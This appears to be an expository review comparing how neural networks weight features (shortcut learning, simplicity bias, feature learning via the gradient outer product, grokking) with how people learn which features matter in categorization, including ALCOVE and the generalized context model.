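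Linear networks showed little bias because neither feature was perfectly predictive. In that case the logistic loss has a single best solution, and making a feature 64 times larger just makes its weight in that solution 64 times smaller. Amplification changes how fast a linear network reaches the solution, but not the solution itself. In the example with cues A and B, both cues were perfectly predictive and infinitely many combinations of weights would have fitted the data, so the speed of learning determined which combination the network learned.

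Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the difference. Training a very wide network approximates regression with a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. For their data, the linear kernel has only one component, so amplifying a feature rescales that component's contribution to the prediction without changing the prediction's shape. In their approximation, the kernel for ReLU units, which turn negative sums into zero, has two components, and amplification changes the balance between them. The network then becomes biased towards the more available feature whenever that feature's amplification times its μ is larger than the other's. For this bias to arise, an 85% feature would need to be only about 1.24 times as large as a 90% feature.

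This formula predicts the direction of the bias but not its size. The proof also assumes that the features vary very little within each category and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof that the bias matters in practice.

A feature in an image can become more available by covering more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features. When the circle's feature was four times as available, the network over-relied on it even if it was less predictive. The researchers found a similar effect in photographs of land birds and water birds. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background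 did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or color from the background.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images where the cues disagreed. On simple shapes, a plain network and a vision transformer followed color almost exclusively. A ResNet also preferred color but made some use of size, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The order barely changed with different random starting weights.

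When Scimeca and colleagues left out color, the networks relied on size instead, so they could use a cue that they would otherwise neglect. The researchers explain the order by the length of the shortest program that could compute each cue. Far more combinations of weights use a simple cue, one with a short program, than a complex one, so training is more likely to find a simple solution. This explanation and the linear theory could both be true, because the first concerns how many solutions are available and the second concerns how quickly training reaches them.

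### How more data can change the preferred feature

Whether a network stays with a shortcut also depends on how many examples it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending a list of labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model that predicts the labels and then corrects its mistakes. With N examples, the total cost is

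bits to describe the model + N × bits needed per label.

A complex model gives a shorter total encoding only once N, the number of examples, is large enough that the bits it saves on labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a complex feature takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Encoding each label takes about 0.47 bits with the shortcut and 0.08 with the complex feature. The complex feature gives the shorter total after 950/0.39, or about 2,450 examples. If the shortcut were right only 80% of the time, it would do so after about 1,480.

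To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one version, the color of the digit also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. Networks relied on color when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In another version, each image contained a small watermark that predicted the answer better than the digit did, but a network could use it only by memorizing many separate patterns. Networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate number of examples and switched to the watermark when they had more. When there were more watermark patterns, networks needed more examples before they switched. More data therefore protects against simple shortcuts but can also lead a network to use complicated ones.

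The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the versions. However, the researchers estimated each feature's complexity by training networks on data where only that feature predicted the answer and measuring how many examples the networks needed. The theory takes as given how hard each feature is for a network to learn, and predicts which one the network will use when both are available. It also assumes that a model uses one feature at a time, but the real networks moved gradually from one to the other. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a network may blend several partly predictive features.

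### Optimizers that learn everything at the same speed

The results on deep linear networks assume plain gradient descent, but developers of large networks mostly use other optimizers, which have different rules for turning the gradient into a change of weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a recent optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. A change to a layer's weights has several independent components, some much larger than others. Muon makes them all roughly the same size before applying the change.

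Dragutinović and colleagues base their theory on a simplified version called spectral gradient descent. In a deep linear network with one hidden layer, it increases the weights for every regularity at the same constant speed. The product of two such weights grows with the square of time, so it reaches strength s after a time proportional to √s. A regularity of strength 3 therefore takes about 1.7 times as long to learn as one of strength 1, and the network finishes learning the weaker one first. Under gradient descent, the network finished learning the stronger one much earlier than the weaker one.

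Whether this helps depends on which feature is the shortcut. In one experiment, every training image showed a handwritten digit and a single lit pixel whose position also identified the digit. The researchers then tested the network on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small batch of examples, reached a higher accuracy than Muon because it learned the digit first. When the pixel was bright enough to be the dominant feature, Muon did better. Earlier papers had claimed that simplicity bias hurts gradient descent when the data contain shortcuts, but this experiment shows that it can also help.

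Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with stochastic gradient descent, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but when trained with Muon it did poorly on that step. In a similar test, linear networks received the same four numbers in seven codes and gave answers through seven outputs, but were trained on only some pairings of codes and outputs. The network trained with gradient descent was also right on the other pairings, while the one trained with spectral gradient descent had memorized its training pairings. These tasks are tiny, and the researchers leave open whether the same happens in large models. They note that a direct comparison at that scale is difficult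 because nobody yet knows how to train very large networks stably with stochastic gradient descent.

Another approach is to make networks learn features that they would otherwise miss. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds with a restricted form of gradient descent. Networks from late rounds contained much more information about CIFAR pictures in their middle layers than networks from early rounds. But ensembles of these networks did no better on images from a new distribution than ensembles of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Another method, which measured diversity by the similarities between a network's responses to different examples, clearly improved on random ensembles in image classification. None of the methods he tried did so in language modeling. Neglected features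 can thus be recovered in simple settings, but there is no general method for recovering them.

### When a network pools cues and when it relies on one

In the earlier example with one strong cue and 101 weak ones, gradient descent used them all. Adding a hidden layer would not by itself change this. All the cues predicted a single output, so if they were uncorrelated with one another, they would count as a single regularity under the theory of Saxe and colleagues. A fully connected linear network would learn one weighted sum, with each weight proportional to the cue's correlation with the label, much as a single unit does in its first step. Cues A and B were learned separately because each had its own hidden unit. A nonlinear network can similarly learn cues separately when they need different feature detectors, as a digit and a photograph of a truck do.

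The reliability of the first cue a network learns also matters, because it determines how much error is left. Suppose the network assigns each label the correct probability given that cue. If the cue is right 90% of the time, a second cue with independent errors still receives 36% of its initial gradient. If the first cue is right 99.9% of the time, the second receives only 0.4%. The strong cue in the earlier example was wrong often enough for the weak ones to remain useful, but in the experiments of Shah and colleagues and Scimeca and colleagues, a single cue could explain every training example.

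A network is more likely to rely on one cue when its starting weights are small and the cues differ in availability, because it then learns the easier-to-extract cue much faster. Larger starting weights reduce this effect because the network relies more on the features it already has and changes them less. But the kernel argument of Hermann and colleagues, which describes networks with large starting weights, still predicts a bias in those with ReLU units. A network also needs enough examples in which the easy cue fails before it learns a complex one.

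A network can also pool many cues and neglect a feature at the same time, because what a person sees as one feature may be thousands of cues to a network. The background of a photograph covers many pixels, and each carries a little information about the label. If gradient descent gives some weight to all of them, their combined influence can exceed that of a small bird in the foreground, just as many copies of a weak cue initially outweighed one strong cue. The network has then combined evidence from many pixels, but a person would describe it as having learned the background and neglected the bird.

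## How a network comes to weight the relevant inputs

In a network with a single unit, an irrelevant cue keeps some weight until further examples correct it. In a network with hidden layers, training also changes which inputs the hidden units respond to. By the end, the first layer may amplify a few relevant inputs and nearly cut off the rest. This resembles selective attention, but the weighting builds up through the same small changes as before, and no part of the network selects the inputs. The result depends on how far the hidden units' weights move from their initial values.

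### Lazy and rich training

In a network with one input x and one hidden unit, a weight a connects the input to the unit and a weight b connects the unit to the output, so the output is abx. If the correct output is x, ab must equal 1. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, so if the steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant throughout training.

If a starts at 10 and b at 0, training ends with a at 10.0005 and b at about 0.1. Nearly all the change is in the output weight, b, so the hidden unit responds to x almost exactly as it did at the start. If both weights start at 0.01, both end at 1, and the unit's response to x grows a hundredfold. Researchers call training lazy when the hidden features barely change and rich when they change substantially.

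A network in lazy training behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) note in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that very wide networks do this under one common scheme for setting the starting weights, while narrower networks learn features. A very wide network has so many hidden units that each has to change only slightly to correct the output. A lazy network can fit its training data, but its hidden units still respond to irrelevant inputs much as they did before training, when their weights were random.

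To show what feature learning adds, the same researchers trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They froze the first layer of one network at its starting weights, an extreme version of lazy training, and trained every layer of the other. Both networks fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained one made significantly fewer errors on new faces. A map of how strongly the fully trained network's first layer responded to each pixel showed a pattern corresponding to glasses.

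### The average gradient outer product

To compare such a picture with what the network uses, researchers measure how much each input affects the output. They take the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. This gradient lists, for each input, the rate at which the output would change if that input changed slightly. Multiplying the list by its own transpose gives a square table, or matrix, whose entry for inputs i and j is the product of their two rates. The average of these matrices over all the training examples is the average gradient outer product.

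Suppose a network has two inputs and its output is x<sub>1</sub>², so the second input has no effect. The gradient is (2x<sub>1</sub>, 0), and three examples give the following:

| Example (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) | Gradient | Entry for x<sub>1</sub> with itself | Other three entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (2, −4) | (4, 0) | 16 | 0 |
| Average | | 8 | 0 |

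The row and column of the second input contain only zeros, however much that input varies. The calculation uses products because gradients can cancel in a plain average. The gradients of the first two examples point in opposite directions and would cancel, although the first input affects the output in both.

The off-diagonal entries show whether inputs act together. If the output were x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, every gradient would be (1, 1) and all four entries would be 1. Raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount would not change the output, so the network would respond only to the sum of the inputs. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) explains that, in general, changing the input has the largest average effect along the directions with the largest eigenvalues of this matrix.

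### The neural feature ansatz

The weights of the first layer form a matrix W with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input. Multiplying its transpose by W gives a matrix W<sup>T</sup>W of the same size as the average gradient outer product. Each entry on its diagonal is the sum of the squared weights leaving one input, which measures how strongly the layer responds to that input. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that, in a trained network,

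W<sup>T</sup>W is proportional to (average gradient outer product)<sup>α</sup>

for some positive power α. An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution. Radhakrishnan and colleagues state it as plain proportionality, with α = 1, and apply it to every layer by taking the gradient with respect to that layer's inputs.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.97 between the two matrices for the first layer on four face-photograph tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie. They also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, where the median correlation was above 0.85. In those experiments they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before computing W<sup>T</sup>W, so the correlation is based on how training changed the weights.

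Some of this agreement follows from the network's structure. If the later layers compute a function g of Wx, the gradient with respect to the inputs is W<sup>T</sup> times the gradient of g. The average gradient outer product is therefore W<sup>T</sup>GW, where G is the corresponding average for the hidden units. When the hidden units affect the output equally and independently, G is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the average gradient outer product is proportional to W<sup>T</sup>W and the ansatz holds for any W, trained or not. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for networks with random, infinitely wide later layers. The theorem explains why the matrices resemble each other, but not how training puts large weights on useful inputs.

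Another of their proofs comes closer to explaining that. It assumes that the first layer starts at zero, the later layers stay fixed, and gradient descent takes a single step. Every hidden unit then has weights proportional to the same list of numbers, which contains, for each input, the average over the examples of the error times that input. If the outputs start at zero, each number is the average of the label times the input. These averages also set the weights in the first step of logistic regression. Both matrices are multiples of the outer product of this list with itself, so their diagonal entries are proportional to the squares of the averages. A cue with an average of 0.8 gets a diagonal entry 16 times as large as a cue with an average of 0.2, and a cue unrelated to the label gets an entry close to zero.

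A network weights inputs by how much they influence its output, which may have little to do with what a person would call relevant. One network trained to detect lipstick was correct on 90.8% of test photographs, but its matrices gave the most weight to the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points. When the researchers joined handwritten digits to color photographs, as Shah and colleagues had done, the first layer gave weight to the digits and little to the photographs. The weighting can still be useful. Networks retrained on only the 2% of pixels with the largest matrix entries did better on new faces than networks trained on whole photographs.

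### Learning features without backpropagation

Backpropagation computes a neural network's weight changes by passing the error backwards through its layers. The average gradient outer product doesn't require backpropagation, since it is defined for any predictor with a smooth output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to add feature learning to kernel machines, which predict a new case's label from its similarity to each training case. They call the result a recursive feature machine.

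The method starts with a matrix M that treats all inputs equally. It fits the kernel machine to the training data, computes the average gradient outer product of the fitted predictor, and makes this the new M. The squared distance between two cases x and z then becomes

(x − z)<sup>T</sup> M (x − z),

and the method fits the predictor again with the new distances. In the two-input example, M has an entry of 8 for the first input and zeros elsewhere. Two cases that differ only in the second input are now at distance zero, so the predictor must treat them as identical. An input that had a strong effect on the first fit gets more weight in the second.

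On the 121 tabular tasks, the recursive feature machine was right 85.4% of the time on average. The same type of kernel without feature learning reached 83.8%, and neural networks reached 79.4%. On 12 tasks with faces, the strongest direction in M had a correlation above 0.99 with the strongest direction in a trained network's first layer, so two very different procedures weighted the pixels in nearly the same way.

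### Where the ansatz fails

The right power, α, depends on the network. Tansley and colleagues prove that α is 1/L for a linear network with L layers, if the training steps are very small and the starting weights of neighboring layers balance each other. For example, if a network has three layers with one unit each, and every weight is 2, its output changes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as fast as its input. The square of that rate is 64, and the square of the first weight is 4, which is 64 to the power 1/3. If the starting weights are unbalanced, the relation still holds eventually, provided that training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

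For nonlinear networks, the ansatz may not hold with any power. Tansley and colleagues consider a function that sets negative inputs to zero and then adds its two inputs. A network can compute it exactly with two ReLU units, one for each input, and its W<sup>T</sup>W then has zeros off the diagonal. But both inputs are positive on a quarter of the examples, so the average gradient outer product has nonzero entries there, and raising it to a positive power doesn't remove them. Adding a third hidden unit that has no effect on the output can make the ansatz hold exactly. So two networks can compute the same function even though only one of them satisfies the ansatz.

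In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) constructed a dataset on which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target was 0.02x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub>, and in all but about one example in 100,000 the four inputs were 1, 1, 0 and 0. At those values, only the first two inputs affect the output, so they dominate the average over the data. But the network needs larger weights for the last two, because their product counts 50 times as much on the rare examples where it isn't zero. The similarity between the two matrices was below 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement.

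The paper's alternative formula reached 0.994 on the same data. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, while the error gradient pushes the useful ones away from it. When training has fully converged, the two must balance, which gives an exact expression for W<sup>T</sup>W. In a recursive feature machine, the formula performs about as well on tabular data as the original update. However, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that it matches a network's weights poorly for most of training and then improves sharply near the end, so it explains little about how the weights reach their final values.

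Even a perfect match between the matrices would not guarantee good predictions. Tansley and colleagues point out that adding a large constant to a correct function ruins every prediction but leaves all the gradients unchanged.

### How noise shrinks the weights of irrelevant inputs

The network with output abx also shows what can happen to an input that predicts nothing. Suppose there are two examples, both with x = 1, and one is labeled +1 and the other −1. The best output is 0, which the network produces whenever a or b is zero. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, use this case to compare gradient descent on the full data with stochastic gradient descent on small batches.

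Start with a at 1 and b at 0. On the full data, the two errors cancel and neither weight changes. The output no longer depends on x, but the hidden unit still responds to it as strongly as before. If training instead takes one example at a time, with a step size of 0.1, the weights move:

| Step | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the example labeled +1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
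| After the example labeled −1 | 0.989 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The output weight has risen and then fallen almost to its starting value, while *a* has shrunk by about 1%. Taking the examples in the opposite order shrinks *a* by the same amount. If this continues, *a* halves in about 70 passes through the data and approaches zero. The input loses its weight because the network keeps making small errors in both directions.

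This also shows one way the ansatz can fail. When a is 1 and b is 0, the output does not depend on x, but W<sup>T</sup>W is still 1. The noise removes this discrepancy by shrinking a, which is left over from the starting weights and has no effect on the output.

Beneventano and colleagues prove that, in deep linear networks, training with small batches further shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs. This extra shrinkage grows with the step size and falls with the batch size. They also trained networks on 15 inputs, only five of which affected the target. Full-batch and small-batch training reached a similar loss, but the weights on the other ten inputs soon stopped shrinking with full batches and kept shrinking towards zero with small ones. The researchers had made two copies of every example, adding noise to one label and subtracting it from the other, which encourages oscillation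 during training.

The effect has exceptions. Beneventano and colleagues note that in ReLU networks some weights on irrelevant inputs can grow. A pixel that is blank in every training image causes no change in its weights, so they keep their random starting values unless training includes weight decay. These weights can cause errors only when a new image is not blank at that pixel.

Traces of the starting weights can remain after training and make a network less accurate on new data. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs and varied the size of its starting weights. With small steps and batches of 128, stochastic gradient descent fitted over 99.5% of the training photographs in every case, but accuracy on new photographs fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6%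 with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed the gap. Smaller batches, which make training noisier, reduced it only from 26.5 to 22.8 points, so noise alone helped little at this step size.

With larger steps and a penalty on squared weights, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. With the optimizer Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the gap was 4.3 points even at the original setting. Das and colleagues conclude that the whole training procedure determines how much a network retains of its starting point. Their results fit the idea that large starting weights keep training lazy, although accuracy and weight size are only indirect evidence of how far the hidden features moved.

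### Grokking and the gradual growth of a rule

Learning a rule is harder than dropping irrelevant inputs, and researchers can watch it happen by training a network on modular arithmetic. Adding numbers modulo 61 works like adding hours on a clock with 61 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 9. Researchers train the network on some of the 3,721 possible sums and test it on the others. It typically gets every training sum right early on but fails on nearly all new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new sums jumps to 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

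From outside, the jump looks like a person finding the right hypothesis. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found the same jump in recursive feature machines, which use neither a neural network nor gradient descent. Their kernel machine fitted the training sums perfectly at every iteration. Its error on new sums hardly changed for about eight iterations, but within a few more it got them all right.

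The matrix M had been changing all along. In the finished matrix, the block relating the first number to the second was striped, with each row repeating the one above, shifted by one place. An entry in such a block depends only on how far apart two numbers are on the clock or, in some cases, on their sum. The block has 3,721 entries but only 61 different values, so it represents the numbers as positions on a circle rather than as 61 unrelated symbols.

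Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the matrix was from this striped pattern and how closely it resembled the finished matrix. Both measures improved steadily from the first iterations, when accuracy on new sums was still near zero. Neural networks trained on the same tasks improved gradually too. The pattern also appears to cause the improvement in accuracy. When the researchers transformed the inputs with random striped matrices, ordinary kernel machines learned the task easily and networks needed far less training.

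A compact rule can therefore form gradually, without the learner adopting it at any one point, and a sudden improvement in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a learner was testing hypotheses. However, the researchers could measure the progress only because they knew which pattern to look for. Modular arithmetic is also unusually clean. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) reports that recursive feature machines perform much worse than neural networks on arithmetic tasks when the training data contain wrong labels, are unbalanced or encode the numbers in complicated ways. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap, so similar features don't guarantee equally good learning.

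A network's accuracy can also jump late in training because it has learned an unintended rule. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 500 pictures of airplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose color indicated the label. The network soon fitted the training pictures and classified about 80% of new ones correctly. Its accuracy on new pictures later rose to 99.4% because its first layer had come to weight the star.

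### How this differs from attention

Unlike human attention, this weighting has no fixed total, so a network can increase its weights on a thousand inputs at once. The weights limit one another only indirectly, because they are all adjusted to reduce the same error and because weight decay penalizes large weights.

The weighting also changes slowly and stops changing when training ends. A person who is told that color no longer matters can ignore it on the next trial. A network must be trained on examples where color doesn't predict the answer, until many small updates undo its reliance on color. It cannot switch to another feature for a single case. An input's effect may still vary between cases, because ReLU units turn on and off, but the fixed weights determine when they do. Some psychological models of categorization also give each feature an attention weight, but as part of a theory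 of how people categorize.

Transformers weight their inputs using a component called attention. It compares a query computed from one position in the input, such as a word, with a key computed from each position it can draw on. It then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The transformer uses these weights to average information from the different positions. It calculates new attention weights for every input, while the weights it learned in training stay fixed.

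Transformer attention thus changes immediately and has a kind of budget, but each calculation has its own, and a large model does many calculations in parallel. The weights also apply to positions in the text. In a description of a mushroom, a large weight on the word "pungent" means that the model is drawing information from that word. Whether the smell affects the model's answer depends on how later layers use that information.

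## How people decide which features matter

People often learn a new category by testing hypotheses about which feature determines the category, and they stop looking at features that prove useless. Psychologists found both habits in experiments with simple figures and clear rules, where testing hypotheses works well. In other tasks, people pick up regularities that they cannot describe. One of the main models of human attention also learns by gradient descent.

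### Strategies for finding a rule

Bruner, Goodnow and Austin laid out 81 cards that varied in four features: the shape, color and number of the figures, and the number of borders. Each feature had three values. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "red circles", and showed the participant one card that fitted it. The participant then pointed to other cards, one at a time, and learned whether each one fitted. A rule could require any of a feature's three values or leave the feature open, which allowed 4<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 255 rules.

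Some participants kept the first card in mind and changed one feature at a time, a strategy called focusing. Suppose the first card shows two red circles with one border. If three red circles with one border also fit the rule, the number of figures doesn't matter. If two green circles with one border don't fit, color matters. Four choices like these settle the rule, and the participant only has to remember the first card and what they have learned about each feature. Other participants used scanning, which meant guessing a rule such as "red" and choosing cards to test it. Scanning can succeed sooner, but participants have to remember which guesses the earlier cards ruled out. When participants couldn't see the cards as they worked, those who focused did better than those who scanned.

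The focusing strategy suits rules that combine features with "and". In *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, McGlynn found that groups working together used this strategy less for rules such as "red or circular, but not both". These rules were also the hardest to find.

### Sudden solutions

In the 1960s, psychologists developed the idea of testing guesses into a mathematical theory called hypothesis theory. In its simplest form, a learner picks one feature and answers according to it, keeping it after a correct answer and picking again after an error. Accuracy should stay at chance until the learner picks the right feature, then jump to 100%.

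A group's average hides such jumps. Suppose each error gives a learner a one in five chance of picking the right feature. Learners who haven't yet solved the problem get half of their answers wrong, so one in ten of them solves it on each trial. The group's accuracy rises smoothly from 50% on the first trial to 83% on the 11th and 94% on the 21st, although no individual improves gradually. Researchers therefore looked only at the trials before each person's solution. Trabasso and Bower (1964), in *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*, report that accuracy on these trials was flat at 50% in several of their earlier studies. A learner who came to rely a little more on the right feature with every trial would normally have improved before the last error.

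Trabasso and Bower then tried a harder problem with 120 students. Orange circles belonged to category 1, orange triangles to 2, blue circles to 3 and blue triangles to 4, while three other features were irrelevant. One group of 40 had to learn all of this. A second group knew how shape worked and had to learn only about color, and a third knew about color and had to learn only about shape. If people solve the two halves independently, the first group's accuracy should equal the product of the other two. On trials 21 to 25, the color and shape groups were right 75% and 85% of the time. The product of these is 64%, and the first group scored 67%. The first group averaged 18.65 errors in total, against a predicted 18.37.

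Trabasso and Bower acknowledge that this multiplication would work whether people learned each half gradually or suddenly, so the case for sudden learning rests on the flat curves. The procedure also encouraged people to test hypotheses, because the experimenter pointed out all five features and told participants that exactly two mattered.

Marvin Levine observed people's hypotheses more directly by inserting several trials without feedback. Participants had no reason to change their hypothesis during these trials, so he could infer it from the pattern of their answers. Most patterns matched a simple one-feature rule. In 1971 he described students who had worked on problems with complicated solutions and then received one with a very simple solution. Many failed to solve it, apparently because the right answer was not among the hypotheses they were trying. A learner that used the delta rule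 on all the features would have learned such a reliable cue within a few trials.

However, people don't always consider one hypothesis at a time. Berger (1974), in *Measures of Information Processing in Concept Identification*, developed a method that gave more detail than Levine's and tested it on 34 undergraduates. Most tried to process information about all the features at once. Schlag-Rey and Suppes, in *Higher-order dimensions in concept identification*, suggest that people draw hypotheses from organized subsets rather than at random. Tracking several hypotheses still differs from gradient descent, because an example can eliminate a hypothesis outright.

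### Six types of category

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published the best-known test of which categories people find hard to learn. They used eight objects that varied in three features with two values each, such as black or white, triangle or square, and large or small. They divided the objects into two categories of four. There are 70 ways to choose the four objects in the first category, but these reduce to six types if it doesn't matter which feature plays which role.

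In type I, a single feature decides the category, so the black objects might go in one category and the white objects in the other. Type II depends on two features together, so one category might contain the black triangles and the white squares, whatever their size. In type IV, one category contains every object that has at least two of three features, such as being black, triangular and large. Types III, V and VI also depend on all three features, and in type VI changing any single feature moves an object to the other category.

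People learned type I fastest, then type II, then types III to V at about the same speed, and type VI slowest. Simple conditioning, in which each feature separately gains strength when it occurs with a category, predicts instead that type II would be harder than type IV. Each feature in type IV matches the category 75% of the time, so a learner could add up the evidence from each one. In type II, each feature matches the category only half the time, so none would gain strength.

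The order of difficulty can't be explained by people linking whole objects to categories and extending those links to similar objects, either. An object in type II shares its category with only one of the three objects that differ from it in a single feature. In type IV the average is one and a half, so similarity should help more with type IV. People seem to have found type II easier because they learned to ignore size.

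Later studies showed that the order of difficulty depends on the materials and instructions. Robert Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri used patches of color that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to attend to separately. With these patches, type II was harder than types III and IV. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues reported in 2013 that type II was no easier than type IV unless the instructions pointed participants towards rules. Both findings fit the idea that the advantage of type II comes from selective attention, but they show that people don't always attend selectively.

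### Where people look

Eye movements give more direct evidence. In 2005, Bob Rehder and Aaron Hoffman repeated Shepard and colleagues' experiment with each feature in its own place on a screen, so that an eye tracker could record which ones people looked at. According to Matsuka and Corter's summary in *Observed attention allocation processes in category learning*, most learners looked at all the features at first and later only at the relevant ones. They usually made this change soon after they stopped making errors.

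Rehder and Hoffman took this pattern to mean that people were remembering whole examples and looking for rules at the same time. The pattern doesn't fit the simplest hypothesis-testing theory, in which learners attend to one feature from the start. People can look at a feature without using it, so we can't tell from eye movements alone which features influenced an answer.

In a second study, Rehder and Hoffman used drawings of insects that no single feature could sort correctly. Most participants did not distribute their gaze in the way two standard models of categorization predicted would be best.

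### Attention weights in the generalized context model

Nosofsky's generalized context model, published in 1986, explains categorization without rules. The learner remembers every example and its category, and judges a new object by its similarity to each of them. The similarity between objects x and y is

similarity = exp(−c × Σ w<sub>i</sub>|x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>|),

where w<sub>i</sub> is the attention weight of feature i, and c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one feature means less to the others. The probability of choosing a category is the new object's total similarity to the examples in that category, divided by its total similarity to all the examples.

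Suppose someone remembers one poisonous mushroom, with a red cap and a pungent smell, and one edible mushroom, with a white cap and no smell. They now see a red mushroom with no smell. Each difference counts as 1, and c is 2:

| Weights of smell and color | Similarity to poisonous mushroom | Similarity to edible mushroom | Probability of "edible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | exp(−1) = 0.37 | exp(−1) = 0.37 | 50% |
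| 0.9 and 0.1 | exp(−1.8) = 0.17 | exp(−0.2) = 0.82 | 83% |

The memories are the same in both rows, but more attention to smell makes the difference in smell count for more, so the new mushroom becomes much more similar to the edible one.

The same calculation explains the order of the six types. Let the learner remember all eight objects, set c to 6, and work out how often the model would put a studied object in the right category:

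| Type | Equal attention to all three features | Attention only to the relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| I | 88% | over 99% |
| II | 79% | 91% |
| IV | 84% | 84% |
| VI | 72% | 72% |

If a learner attends equally to all three features, type IV is easier than type II. If the learner ignores size, which is irrelevant to type II, then type II becomes easier than type IV, as Shepard and colleagues found. Ignoring a feature doesn't help with types IV and VI, because all three features matter. People can therefore seem to follow a rule when they are comparing objects with remembered examples, as long as they attend to the right features.

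The generalized context model doesn't explain how people find the right attention weights. *The quest for simplicity in human learning* (Galdo, Weichart and colleagues, 2022) notes that the model treats attention as effectively fixed. Researchers choose the weights that best fit a set of people's answers, which shows what people attended to but not how each trial changed their attention.

### How ALCOVE learns what to attend to

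John Kruschke filled this gap in 1992 with a network called ALCOVE. Each of its hidden units stands for a remembered example and responds according to the similarity formula, except that the attention strengths don't have to add up to 1. A weight connects each example to each category. After feedback, the network adjusts the attention strengths and these weights by gradient descent.

Take a simplified version with one output, which should be +1 for poisonous mushrooms and −1 for edible ones. The error is the target minus the output. If the learning rate is λ, the changes are

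change in the weight of example m = λ × error × similarity to m

change in attention to feature i = −λ × error × Σ (weight of m × similarity to m × difference from m in feature i),

where the sum covers all the remembered examples.

Smell and color both start with an attention strength of 1. The poisonous example has a weight of +1, and the edible one has a weight of −1. The red mushroom with no smell has a similarity of 0.37 to each example, so the output is 0.37 − 0.37 = 0. The mushroom is edible, so the error is −1. Only the poisonous example differs from it in smell, so attention to smell changes by +0.37λ. Only the edible example differs from it in color, so attention to color changes by −0.37λ. With λ at 0.1, the attention strengths become 1.04 for smell and 0.96 for color.

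After enough examples, ALCOVE puts most of its attention weight on the relevant features, and it learns the six types in roughly the same order as people do. It does this without forming and testing a hypothesis, such as that smell matters. Selective attention therefore doesn't prove that a learner is testing hypotheses, and the learning rule alone doesn't distinguish people from machines.

ALCOVE differs from an ordinary network in its structure. It receives a short list of features that people perceive, and each feature has one attention strength that applies to every remembered example, so a single error can change how much color matters for all of them. Ordinary networks, which researchers have also tested on the six types, have a separate weight from each input to each hidden unit, so no single number controls attention to color.

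### When two features are equally good

People and models like ALCOVE differ when two features both predict the category perfectly. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero gives identical cues the same weight, and Galdo and colleagues note that these attention models likewise predict equal attention to both features. Matsuka and Corter gave people such a task and had them click a mouse to uncover each piece of information. Most participants came to look mainly at one of the two features.

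People had to click to see a second feature, so this may have been a sensible way to save effort. Matsuka and Corter interpret it as people weighing effort against benefits. Another problem for these models is that some people in their first experiment looked at different features for different categories or individual examples, which a model with one attention weight per feature does not predict.

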